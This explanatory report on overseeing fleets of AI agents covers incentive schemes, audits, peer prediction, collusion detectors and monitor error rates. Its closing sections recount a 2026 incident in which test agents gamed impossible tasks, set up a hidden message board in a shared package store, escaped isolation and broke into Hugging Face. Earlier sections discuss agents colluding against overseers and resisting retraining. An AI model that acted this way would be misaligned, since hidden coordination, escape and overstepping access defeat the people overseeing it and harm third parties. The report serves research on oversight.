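For some decisions, satisfying EPIC takes exponentially more communication than just reaching the decision. For others, satisfying DSIC takes exponentially more communication than satisfying EPIC. Both gaps can occur with only two agents.

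EPIC can add a lot of communication. Suppose that agent A needs one of two neighbouring time slots, i or i + 1, out of 1,001. Agent B knows 1,000 yes-or-no facts, but only fact i affects which slot A should get. A can describe its situation in 12 bits and B can then report fact i in one more, so the decision takes 13 bits.

To keep A honest, the company has to charge for the slots. Each slot needs a single price, because A would otherwise describe its situation in whatever way made the slot cheapest. Rubinstein and colleagues chose A's possible preferences so that slot i + 1 must cost almost exactly 2ⁱ more than slot i if fact i is true, and almost the same if it is false. The difference in price between the first slot and the last is the sum of all these steps, and its binary digits spell out all 1,000 of B's facts. An honest procedure therefore needs at least 500 bits in the worst case.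 (It is 500 and not 1,000 because finding the difference takes two runs, one for each slot.)

This construction is extreme, with values ranging from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰. If agents' values need only a few digits and the aim is to maximise their total, the payments add little communication. Lahaie and Parkes found that they add none in auctions of a single item. With several units of each item, a standard method repeats the whole calculation once for each agent, leaving that agent out, which would mean 1,001 calculations for the company's fleet. For some combinations of agents and items, no method does substantially better.

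They also describe an alternative that requires less information, in which each agent receives the sum of what all the others gain. This adds at most one number per agent, but it can be ruinously expensive if the payments are money. It might be practical if the company instead uses points that matter only in training, where the scheme amounts to a shared team reward.

A two-bidder auction shows why DSIC is harder to meet than EPIC. The higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid. If both submit sealed bids, each does best by bidding its true value. But suppose B hears A's bid first, then bids 9 if A bid 8 and 1 otherwise. If the item is worth 8 to A, A loses by bidding honestly but can win the item for 1 by bidding 9. B has no reason to bid this way, so the auction still satisfies EPIC, but it fails DSIC.

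Sealed bids solve the problem here, but sealed reports can be very long. Rubinstein and colleagues consider two groups of items, each of which A and B must split in half between them. Suppose each group has 20 files. In each group, A values its favourite half at 4, the remaining half at 1 and any other selection at 0. For every possible split, B wants one particular half. A can name the two splits it cares about without revealing which halves it prefers, and B can then choose a half from each. This takes about 36 bits and satisfies EPIC.

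The procedure fails dominant-strategy incentive compatibility (DSIC) because B might choose in a way that rewards A for lying. For example, B might leave A the worse half of each group, worth 2 in total, if A names both splits honestly, but leave A its favourite half of the first group, worth 4, if A lies about the second. To rule this out with sealed reports, B would have to state its choice for every possible split, which takes 184,756 bits. Rubinstein and colleagues prove that the communication needed for DSIC grows exponentially with the number of items under any procedure.

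The company can settle for EPIC where it trusts the other agents to follow the procedure. A compromised or malfunctioning agent may behave as oddly as B, and honest agents might then do better by deviating from the procedure. DSIC protects against this, but it may be practical only for simple decisions.

### Random audits

If the company can find out the truth afterwards, it can check a few reports and penalise false ones. An agent that gains g from a false report, faces an audit with probability p and pays a penalty P if caught has reason to be honest when

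p × P > g.

Suppose an agent gains 2 points by claiming to have run a security test that it skipped. If the overseer audits 5% of reports, the penalty has to exceed 40 points to deter this. If the overseer detects only half of the false reports it audits, the penalty has to exceed 80. If it also wrongly penalises 1% of the honest agents it audits, the required penalty rises to about 82, because being honest no longer guarantees that an agent avoids the penalty.

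For a fleet that makes 20,000 changes a day, auditing 5% means 1,000 audits. A penalty of more than 400 points would reduce this to 100 audits, if an agent had that much to lose. If an agent can lose no more than 10 points, the company has to audit more than 20% of reports, which is more than 4,000 a day. The company doesn't have to audit reports that the agent had no reason to invent, such as an admission that it skipped the test.

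Audits can deter false reports even when they are too infrequent to catch offenders reliably. Watching 100 of 1,000 agents has only a 41% chance of including at least one of five offenders, but auditing at the same rate could stop all five from offending if they respond to the penalty. The auditors will then find nothing, which may tempt the company to stop auditing. Agents that notice that audits have stopped will have no reason to stay honest, so the company should commit to an audit rate in advance.

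### Paying for reports that predict other reports

Audits don't help with questions that nobody can settle later at reasonable cost, such as whether a complicated change is well designed. Peer prediction rewards an agent for how well its report predicts another agent's report on the same question. One version pays

log₂ P(other report | this report) − log₂ P(other report).

The score is positive if the agent's report made the other report more predictable.

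Suppose two agents independently review each change, 5% of changes are faulty, and each reviewer is right 90% of the time. Each reviewer then sees a fault in 14% of changes, and most of these are false alarms. The table shows what a reviewer can expect if the other one is honest.

| What the reviewer saw | What it reports | Chance that the other agrees | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fault | A fault | 36% | 0.21 |
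| A fault | No fault | 64% | −0.11 |
| No fault | No fault | 90% | 0.01 |
| No fault | A fault | 10% | −0.23 |

If a company rewarded reviewers only for agreeing with each other, a reviewer who saw a fault would learn not to report it, because the other reviewer probably won't have seen the same one. Peer prediction corrects for this by giving more credit for predicting a rare report. A reviewer then does better by reporting honestly, whether or not it saw a fault, and the company doesn't need to find out which changes were faulty. But if both reviewers always report a fault and the company keeps the same scoring table, each scores 1.35 every time, compared with an average of 0.04 for honest reporting.

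In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) tested peer prediction on language models. A separate model, the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, with and without access to another participant's answer. The other participant's score is how much its answer improves the estimate. The expert can be much weaker than the participants because it does not have to judge which answer is right. A better-informed participant's answer can help it predict the answers of a less-informed one, including the mistakes.

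In the main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer those with high peer-prediction scores over those with low ones. The scores came from four copies of the model, one of them instructed to deceive, and an expert about a sixtieth of their size. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than having the answers judged directly by a model 50 times the expert's size.

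They also tested how well the scores distinguish honest participants from deceptive ones. Direct judging did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction became more reliable as the size gap grew, even when the deceptive models were more than 100 times the judge's size. It took roughly twice the computing time of direct judging.

The theory behind the method is less reassuring for a fleet. It guarantees that honesty is in each agent's interest if the others are honest and all share the same prior beliefs. Qiu and colleagues extend the result to agents with different beliefs, but only approximately and for large groups. Suppose one answer can shift the natural logarithm of another's probability by at most 1, and agents' own estimates also differ by at most 1 on that scale. Their formula then requires about 1,300 participants and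 as many experts to limit the gain from lying to 0.1 with 95% confidence on a yes-or-no question, while the training experiment used four participants and one expert.

The test questions also had known answers, which the researchers used to measure accuracy but not to calculate scores. Most participants in the training experiment were not told to deceive. If most of the company's agents share a blind spot, their reports will predict one another well, and the method could reward the shared error. Qiu and colleagues largely leave collusion to further research.

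### Whether AI agents fit these models

Economists developed these models for people and firms with settled goals. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), raises the question of how the models change when the sender is an AI system. One difference is that the overseer can change the sender's goals through training. In the example with unverified reports, lowering an agent's bias from 0.05 to 0.01 would increase the number of intervals from three to seven.

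But an agent that knows it is in training may want to avoid being changed. If it expects to be retrained after admitting a fault, honesty has a drawback that the cheap-talk model leaves out. UK AISI asks how an agent's awareness of being in training would affect debate, a proposed method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. The company could promise not to train on voluntary admissions, but it would then lose a chance to correct the behaviour those admissions reveal.

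Losing points may also have no effect on what an AI agent does, in which case P is zero and no audit rate will deter it. Even then, penalties applied during training can make false reports less common in later versions of the model. If all 1,000 agents run on one model and misreport 1% of the time, auditing 1,000 reports a day would turn up about ten false ones, which the company could use to correct all the agents.

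The overseer may underestimate g because it may not know everything an agent can do. UK AISI cites the economist Gabriel Carroll, who showed in 2015 that paying an agent a fixed share of the outcome is the best contract when the employer doesn't know the agent's options. Carroll assumed that none of those options could severely harm the employer. UK AISI wants to drop this assumption for AI agents and asks how to balance reducing the risk of harm against keeping the model useful.

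An overseer can often read some of an agent's reasoning, whereas the receiver in a cheap-talk model sees only the sender's message. UK AISI notes that AI systems may be able to share code or reasoning to make their commitments more credible. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Information Asymmetries and Transparency* invites research on agents that reveal and verify private information under agreed conditions. Reading an agent's reasoning can expose a false report, but an agent that knows the overseer reads its reasoning may shape it to influence the overseer, as it would a report.

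UK AISI also asks whether an overseer who knows an AI system is trying to deceive it could learn more by restricting the format of the system's messages. The cheap-talk example suggests that restrictions can at least be harmless. With a bias of 0.05, a form with three boxes collects everything a free-text report could credibly convey, and gives the agent less room to argue for a lighter review.

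## Detecting agents that coordinate against the overseer

An overseer can learn from comparing two agents' reports only if the agents decide separately what to say. Collusion is secret cooperation among agents against the interests of the overseer or a third party. It defeats the comparison even when the comparison makes honesty the best choice for each agent acting alone.

### When two agents agree on a story

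Suppose an author agent has skipped the security test on a change, and a reviewer agent knows this. The overseer asks each of them whether the test ran. If both admit that it didn't, the author runs it now and neither agent gains or loses points. If both claim that it ran, the overseer believes them and each gains 2 points. If their answers differ, the overseer investigates, takes 10 points from the liar and gives 3 to the honest agent. Each cell gives the author's points first.

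| | Reviewer admits the gap | Reviewer claims the test ran |
|---|---|---|
| Author admits the gap | 0, 0 | 3, −10 |
| Author claims the test ran | −10, 3 | 2, 2 |

Each agent does better by telling the truth whatever the other says, earning 0 instead of −10 if the other is truthful and 3 instead of 2 if the other lies. The scheme therefore satisfies dominant-strategy incentive compatibility, the stricter of the two standards in the previous section. But the agents earn more if both lie (2 each) than if both tell the truth (0 each). If they can commit to the same lie, the overseer receives two matching reports and has no reason to investigate. Peer prediction has the same weakness, since reviewers who always report a fault can outscore honest ones.

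Agents that meet repeatedly can collude without a binding agreement. An agent that breaks the agreement gains 1 extra point immediately, but if its partner tells the truth from then on, it loses 2 points on every later occasion. If each occasion is followed by another with probability δ, keeping the agreement earns each agent an expected 2/(1 − δ) points, while breaking it earns 3. The agreement therefore holds whenever δ is at least one third.

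At δ = 0.9 the agreement is worth 20 points, so the overseer would have to reward honesty with more than that. The pair could then earn more by taking turns exposing each other (a reward of 20 minus a fine of 10 leaves 10 points) than by lying together (4 points). To prevent this, the overseer would also have to raise the fine above 16.

Pairing agents at random makes repeat meetings rare. In a fleet of 1,000, an author has a 1 in 999 chance of getting the same reviewer next time. Random pairing helps less if all the agents run on one model and follow the same rule for dealing with one another, since any reviewer will support the author's story.

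### Paying a supervisor to report

In 1986 the economist Jean Tirole analysed collusion between a supervisor and the worker it supervises. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence against the worker, which it can hide but not forge, and the worker may offer something in return for silence. Tirole's remedy is for the employer to pay the supervisor more for the evidence than the worker would pay to suppress it. If a worker would lose F when the evidence comes out, and each point it gives away is worth only k points to the supervisor, the reward has to exceed

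k × F.

In the earlier audit example, the company checked 5% of reports and needed a fine of more than 40 points to deter agents from lying about tests. If an auditor agent does the checking, an agent that lied would give it up to 40 points to stay silent. With k = 0.6, the company has to reward the auditor with more than 24 points for each piece of evidence. If the company audits only 0.5% of reports, the fine has to exceed 400 points and the reward has to exceed 240. Rare audits with large fines deter lone offenders with little checking, but they also increase the bribe an offender would offer the auditor.

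The company is sometimes better off ignoring the auditor. If evidence of a skipped test is worth only 20 points to the company, it shouldn't pay 24 points to get that evidence. But if it doesn't pay, it has to treat a clean report as uninformative, because authors can buy the auditor's silence.

The remedy also depends on the company paying only for evidence that the auditor can't invent, such as a signed log with a missing entry. If the company pays for unfavourable opinions about code, auditors will have a reason to supply them.

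Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort later studied colluding agents that keep secrets from each other. Each may understate what it gains from a deal, so they can fail to agree on terms. The overseer can take some advantage of this, although comparing reports achieves less than it would if the agents acted separately.

These obstacles may be smaller for AI agents. Copies of the same model with access to the same files have less private information to bargain over, and an auditor whose goals already favor the change does not need a bribe to approve it.

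### A supervisor that has to be diligent

Even an honest supervisor may put too little effort into monitoring. *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) models a system designer who can't observe what individual agents do. In the basic version, the system measures their performance mechanically. In the extended version, a supervisory agent measures it, and the signal becomes more accurate as the supervisor spends more effort. The supervisor is self-interested too, so the designer has to set incentives for both the supervisor and the agents it monitors.

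Each worker i chooses an effort eᵢ at a cost of

½cᵢeᵢ²,

where a more efficient agent has a lower cᵢ. Doubling its effort therefore quadruples an agent's cost. The designer chooses the number of agents and their rewards together. Ray's main result is that the best team size depends on conditions such as uncertainty and the cost of resources, but the best rewards do not. A designer should respond to a change in conditions by adding or removing agents, whereas older models would adjust the rewards. The result still holds when a supervisory agent does the monitoring. Ray also finds that when better agents cost more, the most efficient arrangement matches the best supervisors with the best workers.

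Ray's model assumes identical workers that respond to rewards and penalties, and Ray leaves empirical tests to future research. The results concern how much effort a supervisor makes, while Tirole studies what a supervisor does with the evidence it finds. A reward large enough to make a supervisor diligent may be far smaller than the bribe a worker would offer for its silence. Matching the best with the best could also make the same leading AI model both supervisor and worker, and the two agents would be especially likely to share goals and blind spots.

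### Three kinds of detector

If incentives don't prevent collusion, the overseer has to detect it. Detectors can examine what the agents did, what they wrote, or what their models computed.

| Detector | What the overseer must see | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome test | Every agent's actions and the rewards they produced | A benchmark for honest cooperation and, to measure a group's advantage, a list of suspects |
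| Message test | Transcripts, including private channels | A person or model that recognises signs of collusion |
| Activation probe | The internal activations of all the agents in the group | Labelled examples of collusion and access to the models |

#### Judging actions against cooperative play

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested outcomes in simulated hospitals, software teams and meeting schedules. The agents discuss a plan, then each makes choices that together determine a joint reward. The system's overall regret is the gap between the best possible joint reward and the actual one.

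An agent's regret is the most it could have earned by changing only its own choice, minus what it earned. The coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside a suspected group minus the average regret of those inside it. If two suspects each have a regret of 1 point and the other agents each have a regret of 3, the coalition advantage is 2.

In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a private channel without asking them to misuse it. The pair's advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models tested, compared with 15 when the two agents were also told to maximise their own joint reward. The count of 11 is weak evidence by itself. If the channel had no effect, and rises and falls were equally likely, at least 11 models would show a rise about a third of the time, and at least 15 would do so 1% of the time. The private channel also gave the pair more room to communicate,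 and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate this from the effect of secrecy.

An overseer that looks only at overall performance can miss collusion. In the hospital simulation, some colluding groups included the agent that controlled shared resources. When these groups served their own interests, their regret was 0.02 to 0.08, and overall regret matched the level without collusion (0.04 to 0.09). Overall regret rose to between 0.16 and 0.30 only when such groups tried to lower the total, even at their own expense.

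The coalition advantage can reveal coordination that doesn't show up in the total, but the audits assume that the overseer already knows which agents to suspect. The benchmark is also hard to calculate for large groups, since even ten agents with ten options each have 10 billion possible combinations of choices. A company would usually have to compare a team with normal runs of the same task, which the framework allows, and would need some assurance that the agents behaved honestly in those runs.

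#### Looking for collusion in messages

In the same experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored the agents' messages from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion. The private channel alone raised the score by at least one point for only two of the 19 models, but the channel combined with instructions to favour the pair did so for 15.

Agents' messages often did not match their actions. Across models, the correlation between the change in the message score and the change in the pair's advantage was −0.24 without instructions and −0.14 with them. Nakamura and colleagues found agents that wrote plans to collude but then often chose harmless actions. Other pairs gained an advantage without writing anything the judge found suspicious. An overseer with only transcripts will therefore miss some collusion and investigate some plans that the agents never carried out.

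A judge's success also depends on whether it knows what to look for. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) tested transcript judges on a four-player card game. In 20 games, two players coordinated covertly through ordinary conversation, and in another 20 there was no collusion.

| Transcript judge | Collusive games flagged | Honest games flagged |
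|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, no guidance | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Qwen3-32B, with a description of the threat | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no guidance | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, with a description of the threat | 19 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, with a description and similar examples | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, with examples from a different task | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

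The perfect score shows that the transcripts contained enough evidence, but an overseer rarely has examples of the scheme it is looking for. Twenty honest games are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a judge that wrongly flags one honest game in ten would still flag none of the 20 about 12% of the time.

#### Comparing activations across agents

In work first published in April 2026 and since revised, Rose and colleagues mainly studied probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. In their training task, four agents discuss a decision and vote. Two of them have secret instructions to push the worse option and a private channel to plan in. The researchers kept only the 36 runs in which both colluders clearly coordinated and voted as planned, and trained a probe to distinguish the colluders' activations from the honest agents'.

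The probe scores each agent, and the detector combines the scores for the group. One method takes the highest score. Another subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. If the scores are 3, 2.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the result is 2.75 − 0.25 = 2.5, which suggests that two agents differ from the others.

The best method reached an AUROC of 1.00 for all four models on committee decisions from fields left out of training, and 0.99 or 1.00 on the card game. On six new kinds of group work, including code review and news writing, the best score ranged from 0.72 for the smallest model to 0.93 for the largest, and no method was best in every case.

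Despite these scores, detection was less effective at a practical alarm threshold. With false alarms limited to 1%, the best method caught only 38% of the collusive runs on the new kinds of work with Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model. This figure is uncertain because there were only 36 honest runs, so a single false alarm would have meant a false alarm rate of nearly 3%.

Larger groups made detection harder. With Qwen3-32B, Rose and colleagues doubled the group to eight agents but kept two colluders. On the new kinds of work, the AUROC of the highest-score method fell from 0.84 to 0.51, which is close to chance. If a company pooled the scores of 1,000 agents, there would be far more honest agents who could get a high score by accident.

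### What collusion probes respond to

All the colluders in the training data had instructions to collude, and none of the honest agents did. A probe could therefore score well by detecting the instructions. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) tested this possibility with 2,500 committee discussions among three to eight agents running on Qwen3-14B. In 1,000 of them, some agents had instructions to collude.

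They added two controls that a good detector should not flag. In one, agents received private instructions and a private channel but used them to coordinate honestly. In the other, agents received the colluders' instructions and a note saying they had decided to refuse, and they refused in private.

| Probe and comparison | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Rose and colleagues' method, colluders against honest private coordinators | 0.60 |
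| Rose and colleagues' method, colluders against refusers | 0.46 |
| Probe trained with both controls as harmless examples, colluders against refusers | 1.00 |
| The same probe, with the instructions and private messages removed | 0.61 |
| Probe trained on agents' free choices, with the same text removed | 0.73 |

The published method could not separate agents that colluded from agents that refused. Training with the controls seemed to fix this, but most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers removed the instructions and private messages and reran the model on only the agents' public messages. The probe had apparently relied on the collusion instructions and the note about refusing. On a code-review task and two other models, it still scored between 0.75 and 0.80 without this text, so some other signal remained. Removing the text also gives the probe unfamiliar input, which may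 itself lower its score.

Rose and colleagues' method shares this problem with another published detector, AcMAS, which flags agents whose activations differ from normal. When Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt AcMAS, their version flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers and 76% of honest private coordinators.

Timing can also inflate scores. After a vote, a rule that flags any group with a vote for the colluders' option has an AUROC of 0.990 without examining the agents. Before the vote, the same rule detects nothing. The scores of two transcript judges also fell from 0.97 to 0.67 when they had to decide before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman therefore score every attempt before the vote, including those that later fail.

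A probe can outperform transcript monitors even if the monitors read well, because the transcript may contain little evidence of collusion. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the chosen option before the vote. A classifier given every agent's public position in every round caught only 5% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. A better monitor would therefore have gained little from the public discussion. An overseer who can record the private channel is in a much better position to detect collusion.

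Most of the earlier performance disappears under these controls. With false alarms limited to 1%, Rose and colleagues' method caught 6% of attempts before the vote. The probe trained with the controls caught 86%, but it also flagged 59% of the discussions in which agents had the instructions but did not act on them.

Mohsin and Rahman looked for a signal of the decision to collude by giving agents identical instructions and letting each choose whether to join the collusion. A probe trained on these choices caught 45% of attempts in the main test at a 1% false-alarm rate. Suppose the company divides its fleet into 200 teams of five, checks each team once a day, and one team is colluding. The probe would raise about two false alarms a day and catch the colluding team on 45% of days, so fewer than one alarm in five would be real. At a 0.1% false-alarm rate, it catches only 24% of attempts, but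 more than half the alarms would be real.

The probes detected more than text in the prompt, however. Mohsin and Rahman trained some agents on colluders' replies so that they pursued the same kind of goal without any instructions. The probe trained with the controls separated these agents from similarly trained honest ones with an AUROC of 0.995. At its existing threshold, it flagged every group that contained them, but also 21% of the honest groups. The probe trained on free choices raised no false alarms but caught only 14%. The training may also have left traces of the colluders' style, and the probes could have responded to those.

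Evidence on collusion that arises without instructions or special training is thin and partly contradictory. Rose and colleagues tested detection methods in a setting where agents judge each other's work and sometimes approve what they should reject. Their best method scored 0.73, and three of their five methods did no better than chance. In the same setting, Mohsin and Rahman's probe scored 0.50, while a simple word-based classifier scored 0.89 because the agents discussed the collusion openly. Rose and colleagues found open discussion in only 2 of 229 collusive cases. The difference may arise because they generated their own episodes and searched only the agents' justifications and later reflections. They also can't tell whether their agents colluded deliberately or just judged poorly.

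A company that writes its agents' instructions gains little from a probe that detects them. The probe could be more useful when an attacker has slipped instructions into a file or an agent has picked up a harmful goal in training.

### Measures from competition law

Competition authorities have long dealt with firms that coordinate their accounts, and researchers have begun to apply the authorities' methods to AI. Nakamura and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Idowu and colleagues that maps anti-collusion measures from human institutions onto systems of AI agents.

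Leniency is one such measure. The first member of a cartel to confess escapes punishment, which gives each member a reason to fear the others. Suppose two agents gain 2 points each by lying about a test, and an agent whose partner confesses first pays 40. If an agent expects its partner to confess with probability q, staying silent is worth

2(1 − q) − 40q,

while confessing first is worth 0. Silence is the better choice only if q is below about 4.8%, so a small amount of distrust is enough to break the agreement. Without leniency, an agent that confesses pays the fine as well, and even one that distrusts its partner may stay silent.

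Leniency may work less well on AI agents than on firms. Copies of one model may predict each other's choices well enough to keep q near zero. An agent that stops running after each task may have nothing to lose from a later fine. None of the experiments described above tested leniency on agents.

Market regulators look for patterns that honest competition would rarely produce. In 2003 the economists Patrick Bajari and Lixin Ye proposed testing for collusion in auctions by checking whether firms' bids are still correlated after accounting for known differences in their costs. The company could apply the same idea to its reviewers. If two reviewers would be expected to both miss the same fault 1% of the time but do so 8% of the time, the pair deserves investigation, although honest copies of one model could produce the same pattern.

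Surveillance can also find harm when there is no agreement to confess. Rose and colleagues cite work by Fish and colleagues (2024) in which AI pricing agents settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. An authority that compares prices with a competitive benchmark could notice this, although it might struggle to prove that anyone broke a rule.

Nakamura and colleagues report that auditing the private channel significantly reduced collusion among AI agents, as did checking agents' claims before others acted on them. The company could do both, since it owns the workspace and can compare a claim that a test ran with the test server's log. Forbidding collusion seems less effective. Rose and colleagues cite a study of simulated markets by Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in which written prohibitions alone did not stop agents from colluding when under pressure to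 perform.

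## Reading the records and reconstructing what happened

A company that audits private channels and compares agents' claims with server logs will collect plenty of evidence, but someone still has to find the relevant evidence in time to act on it and work out what it means.

### Nine real alarms among a thousand

Suppose the company's 1,000 agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which ten are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Each day it raises nine real alarms and about 1,000 false ones. At five minutes each, checking them all takes 84 hours a day, or more than ten full-time reviewers. A team with time to check only 100 alarms, picked at random, will find about one of the ten harmful actions.

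The monitor does badly because harmful actions are rare. A flagged action is about 90 times more likely to be harmful than an average action, but only about 1 in 10,000 actions is harmful. For half of the flagged actions to be harmful, the monitor could flag no more than one in 11,000 harmless actions.

A second monitor can recheck the flagged actions. If it has the same error rates as the first but makes independent mistakes, about eight real alarms and ten false ones remain. If it runs on the same model and makes the same mistakes, all 1,000 false alarms remain.

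The company can also learn more from the alarms by grouping them by agent. Each agent takes about 100 actions a day, so an honest agent sets off one false alarm a day on average. If a single agent takes all ten harmful actions, it will set off about ten alarms. If the company investigated every agent with eight or more alarms in a day, it would catch this agent 97% of the time and investigate an honest one about once in four months.

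Grouping alarms by agent works only if false alarms are spread evenly across honest agents. An agent whose job is to test security might set off dozens every day. Grouping by agent also fails if ten agents each take one harmful action, although grouping by file or project might then reveal a pattern.

### Naming the agent that caused a failure

Once an alarm proves real, the company has to find out which agent caused the problem and at what step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested whether language models can do this in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). They collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, with labels for the agent responsible and the step where it made the decisive error, and tried three automated methods. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's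 o1 and DeepSeek R1 were not good enough for practical use either.

Those models are old by now, and newer ones may do much better. At the accuracy Zhang and colleagues measured, a company that restarted the named agent after each of 100 failures would restart the wrong one about 46 times. Even a correct name would often help little, because the company usually needs to know at which step the agent went wrong to know what to repair.

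The company can check a suspected step by correcting it and running the work again from that point. For the login module, it would restore the permission check and let the later agents repeat their work. It needs several runs with the correction and several without. If the leak recurs in eight of ten runs without the correction and two of ten with it, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

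Sometimes more than one agent is responsible for a failure. In the earlier example, the leak requires choices by two agents, and correcting either choice prevents it. A method that can identify only one agent will therefore miss at least one of the two.

### Organising a record around decisions

Long records are harder to use than short ones. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave models the records of real coding sessions and asked which of the agent's decisions a person should check. On average, three models cited at least one correct piece of evidence 67% of the time in the shortest third of sessions and 42% of the time in the longest third. The longest sessions typically had about 86,000 tokens, not much more than the roughly 65,000 that one of the company's agents produces in a day.

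Sun and colleagues tried to help the monitor by reorganising the record. A program that uses no language model splits the record into pieces, notes where each came from, and groups them into behaviours. A behaviour consists of a request, the agent's action and the response in a coding session, or a condition, an operation and a result in finished code. The program then groups related behaviours, links the groups where the code connects them, and gives the monitor a selection with references to the original record.

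They compared this with the unorganised material on three tests of 100 cases each:

- SpecGAP deletes requirements from a task document. The monitor has to find behaviour in the finished code that the document no longer specifies.
- SilentSwap changes five documented behaviours in a program without causing any existing test to fail. The monitor has to find and explain the changes.
- FeedbackTrace uses real sessions and stops just before the user objects to something. The monitor has to identify the decision behind the objection.

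The table gives averages over the eight models tested, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | What the monitor had to do | Original material | Organised material |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Find the relevant code | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| SpecGAP | Name the missing requirement | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| SilentSwap | Find the changed lines | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| SilentSwap | Explain the change | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| FeedbackTrace | Cite a correct piece of evidence | 0.51 | 0.56 |
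| FeedbackTrace | Name the decision to check | 0.42 | 0.47 |

All eight models got better at finding evidence on all three tests. Their understanding improved less, most clearly on SilentSwap. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised its score for finding changed lines from 0.46 to 0.67, but its score for explaining the changes stayed at 0.60. On the real sessions, GPT-5.6 Terra became slightly worse at naming the decision to check. In the company, an organised record might help a reviewer find the deleted permission check quickly but not help them see that strangers can now read customer records.

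Even with the organised material, no model scored above 0.52 for naming the decision a user would object to. Two other language models assigned these scores for understanding. The test may miss some of the worst decisions, because users didn't object to harmful choices they never noticed.

Sun and colleagues also added the method to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for five research tasks. Codex then disclosed problems that it had not mentioned before, such as validation data that had leaked into training. Five selected cases are weak evidence of how often this would happen. The main experiments scored the monitors, not the people who would have to act on their findings. Each case covered one session or one program rather than many agents working together.

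### Testing the people who read the records

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that companies test human reviewers by asking them to reconstruct a sample of workflows and measuring how accurate they are, how long they take and how many handoffs they miss.

The company needs workflows whose true history it knows, either because it staged them or has already traced them thoroughly. It should count how many whole chains a reviewer reconstructs correctly, as well as how many individual handoffs. If a chain has twelve handoffs and errors are independent, a reviewer who correctly identifies 95% of handoffs will get the whole chain right only 54% of the time. The time a reconstruction takes also matters, because one that takes three days can explain a leak that developed in two, like the one from the login module, but can't help prevent it.

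The same test can show whether a new display is worth having. Half the reviewers could use a log sorted by time and the other half a record organised by task. The company would need a fairly large sample, because a rise from 10 complete reconstructions out of 20 to 15 out of 20 could easily be due to chance. It could also delete an entry from the records of some workflows to find out whether reviewers notice the gap or fill it with a plausible guess.

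### How isolated agents found one another

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had a lot of data about these agents, but it connected them with the attack only after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given software weakness. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents were supposed to work in isolation and without internet access. But they could all fetch software packages from the same internal store, and they began using it to leave messages for each other.

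METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research. The investigation found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

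Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. One of them became a coordinator and sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 agents that METR picked at random had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Nobody had given it a central position, so only a graph of actual interactions could have revealed its role.

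### What people noticed and when

OpenAI's staff were the first to see agents using a message board, but Hugging Face was the first to detect the break-in.

| Date | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left messages in the software store and reached the internet | An internal OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the store | An alert led responders to the evaluation and its message board, but on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
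| 4–5 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | OpenAI found the intrusion, took the store offline and rebuilt it |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new board | OpenAI's timeline lists no alert |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced the break-in, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
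| 19 July | Took over more of OpenAI's own systems | An alert led OpenAI to stop the evaluation |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits language models that sort through security data with detecting an intrusion. The system revealed the intrusion by connecting several signals, none of which was enough on its own. The attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face later improved its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that its response had been slower than it wanted.

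OpenAI writes that the agents took under 13 hours to go from running code on a single Hugging Face machine to controlling several groups of machines. After OpenAI's own alert on 19 July, responders took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the evaluation, and in that time agents read 956 stored secrets, including passwords and keys for security tools.

### Which missing information would have mattered

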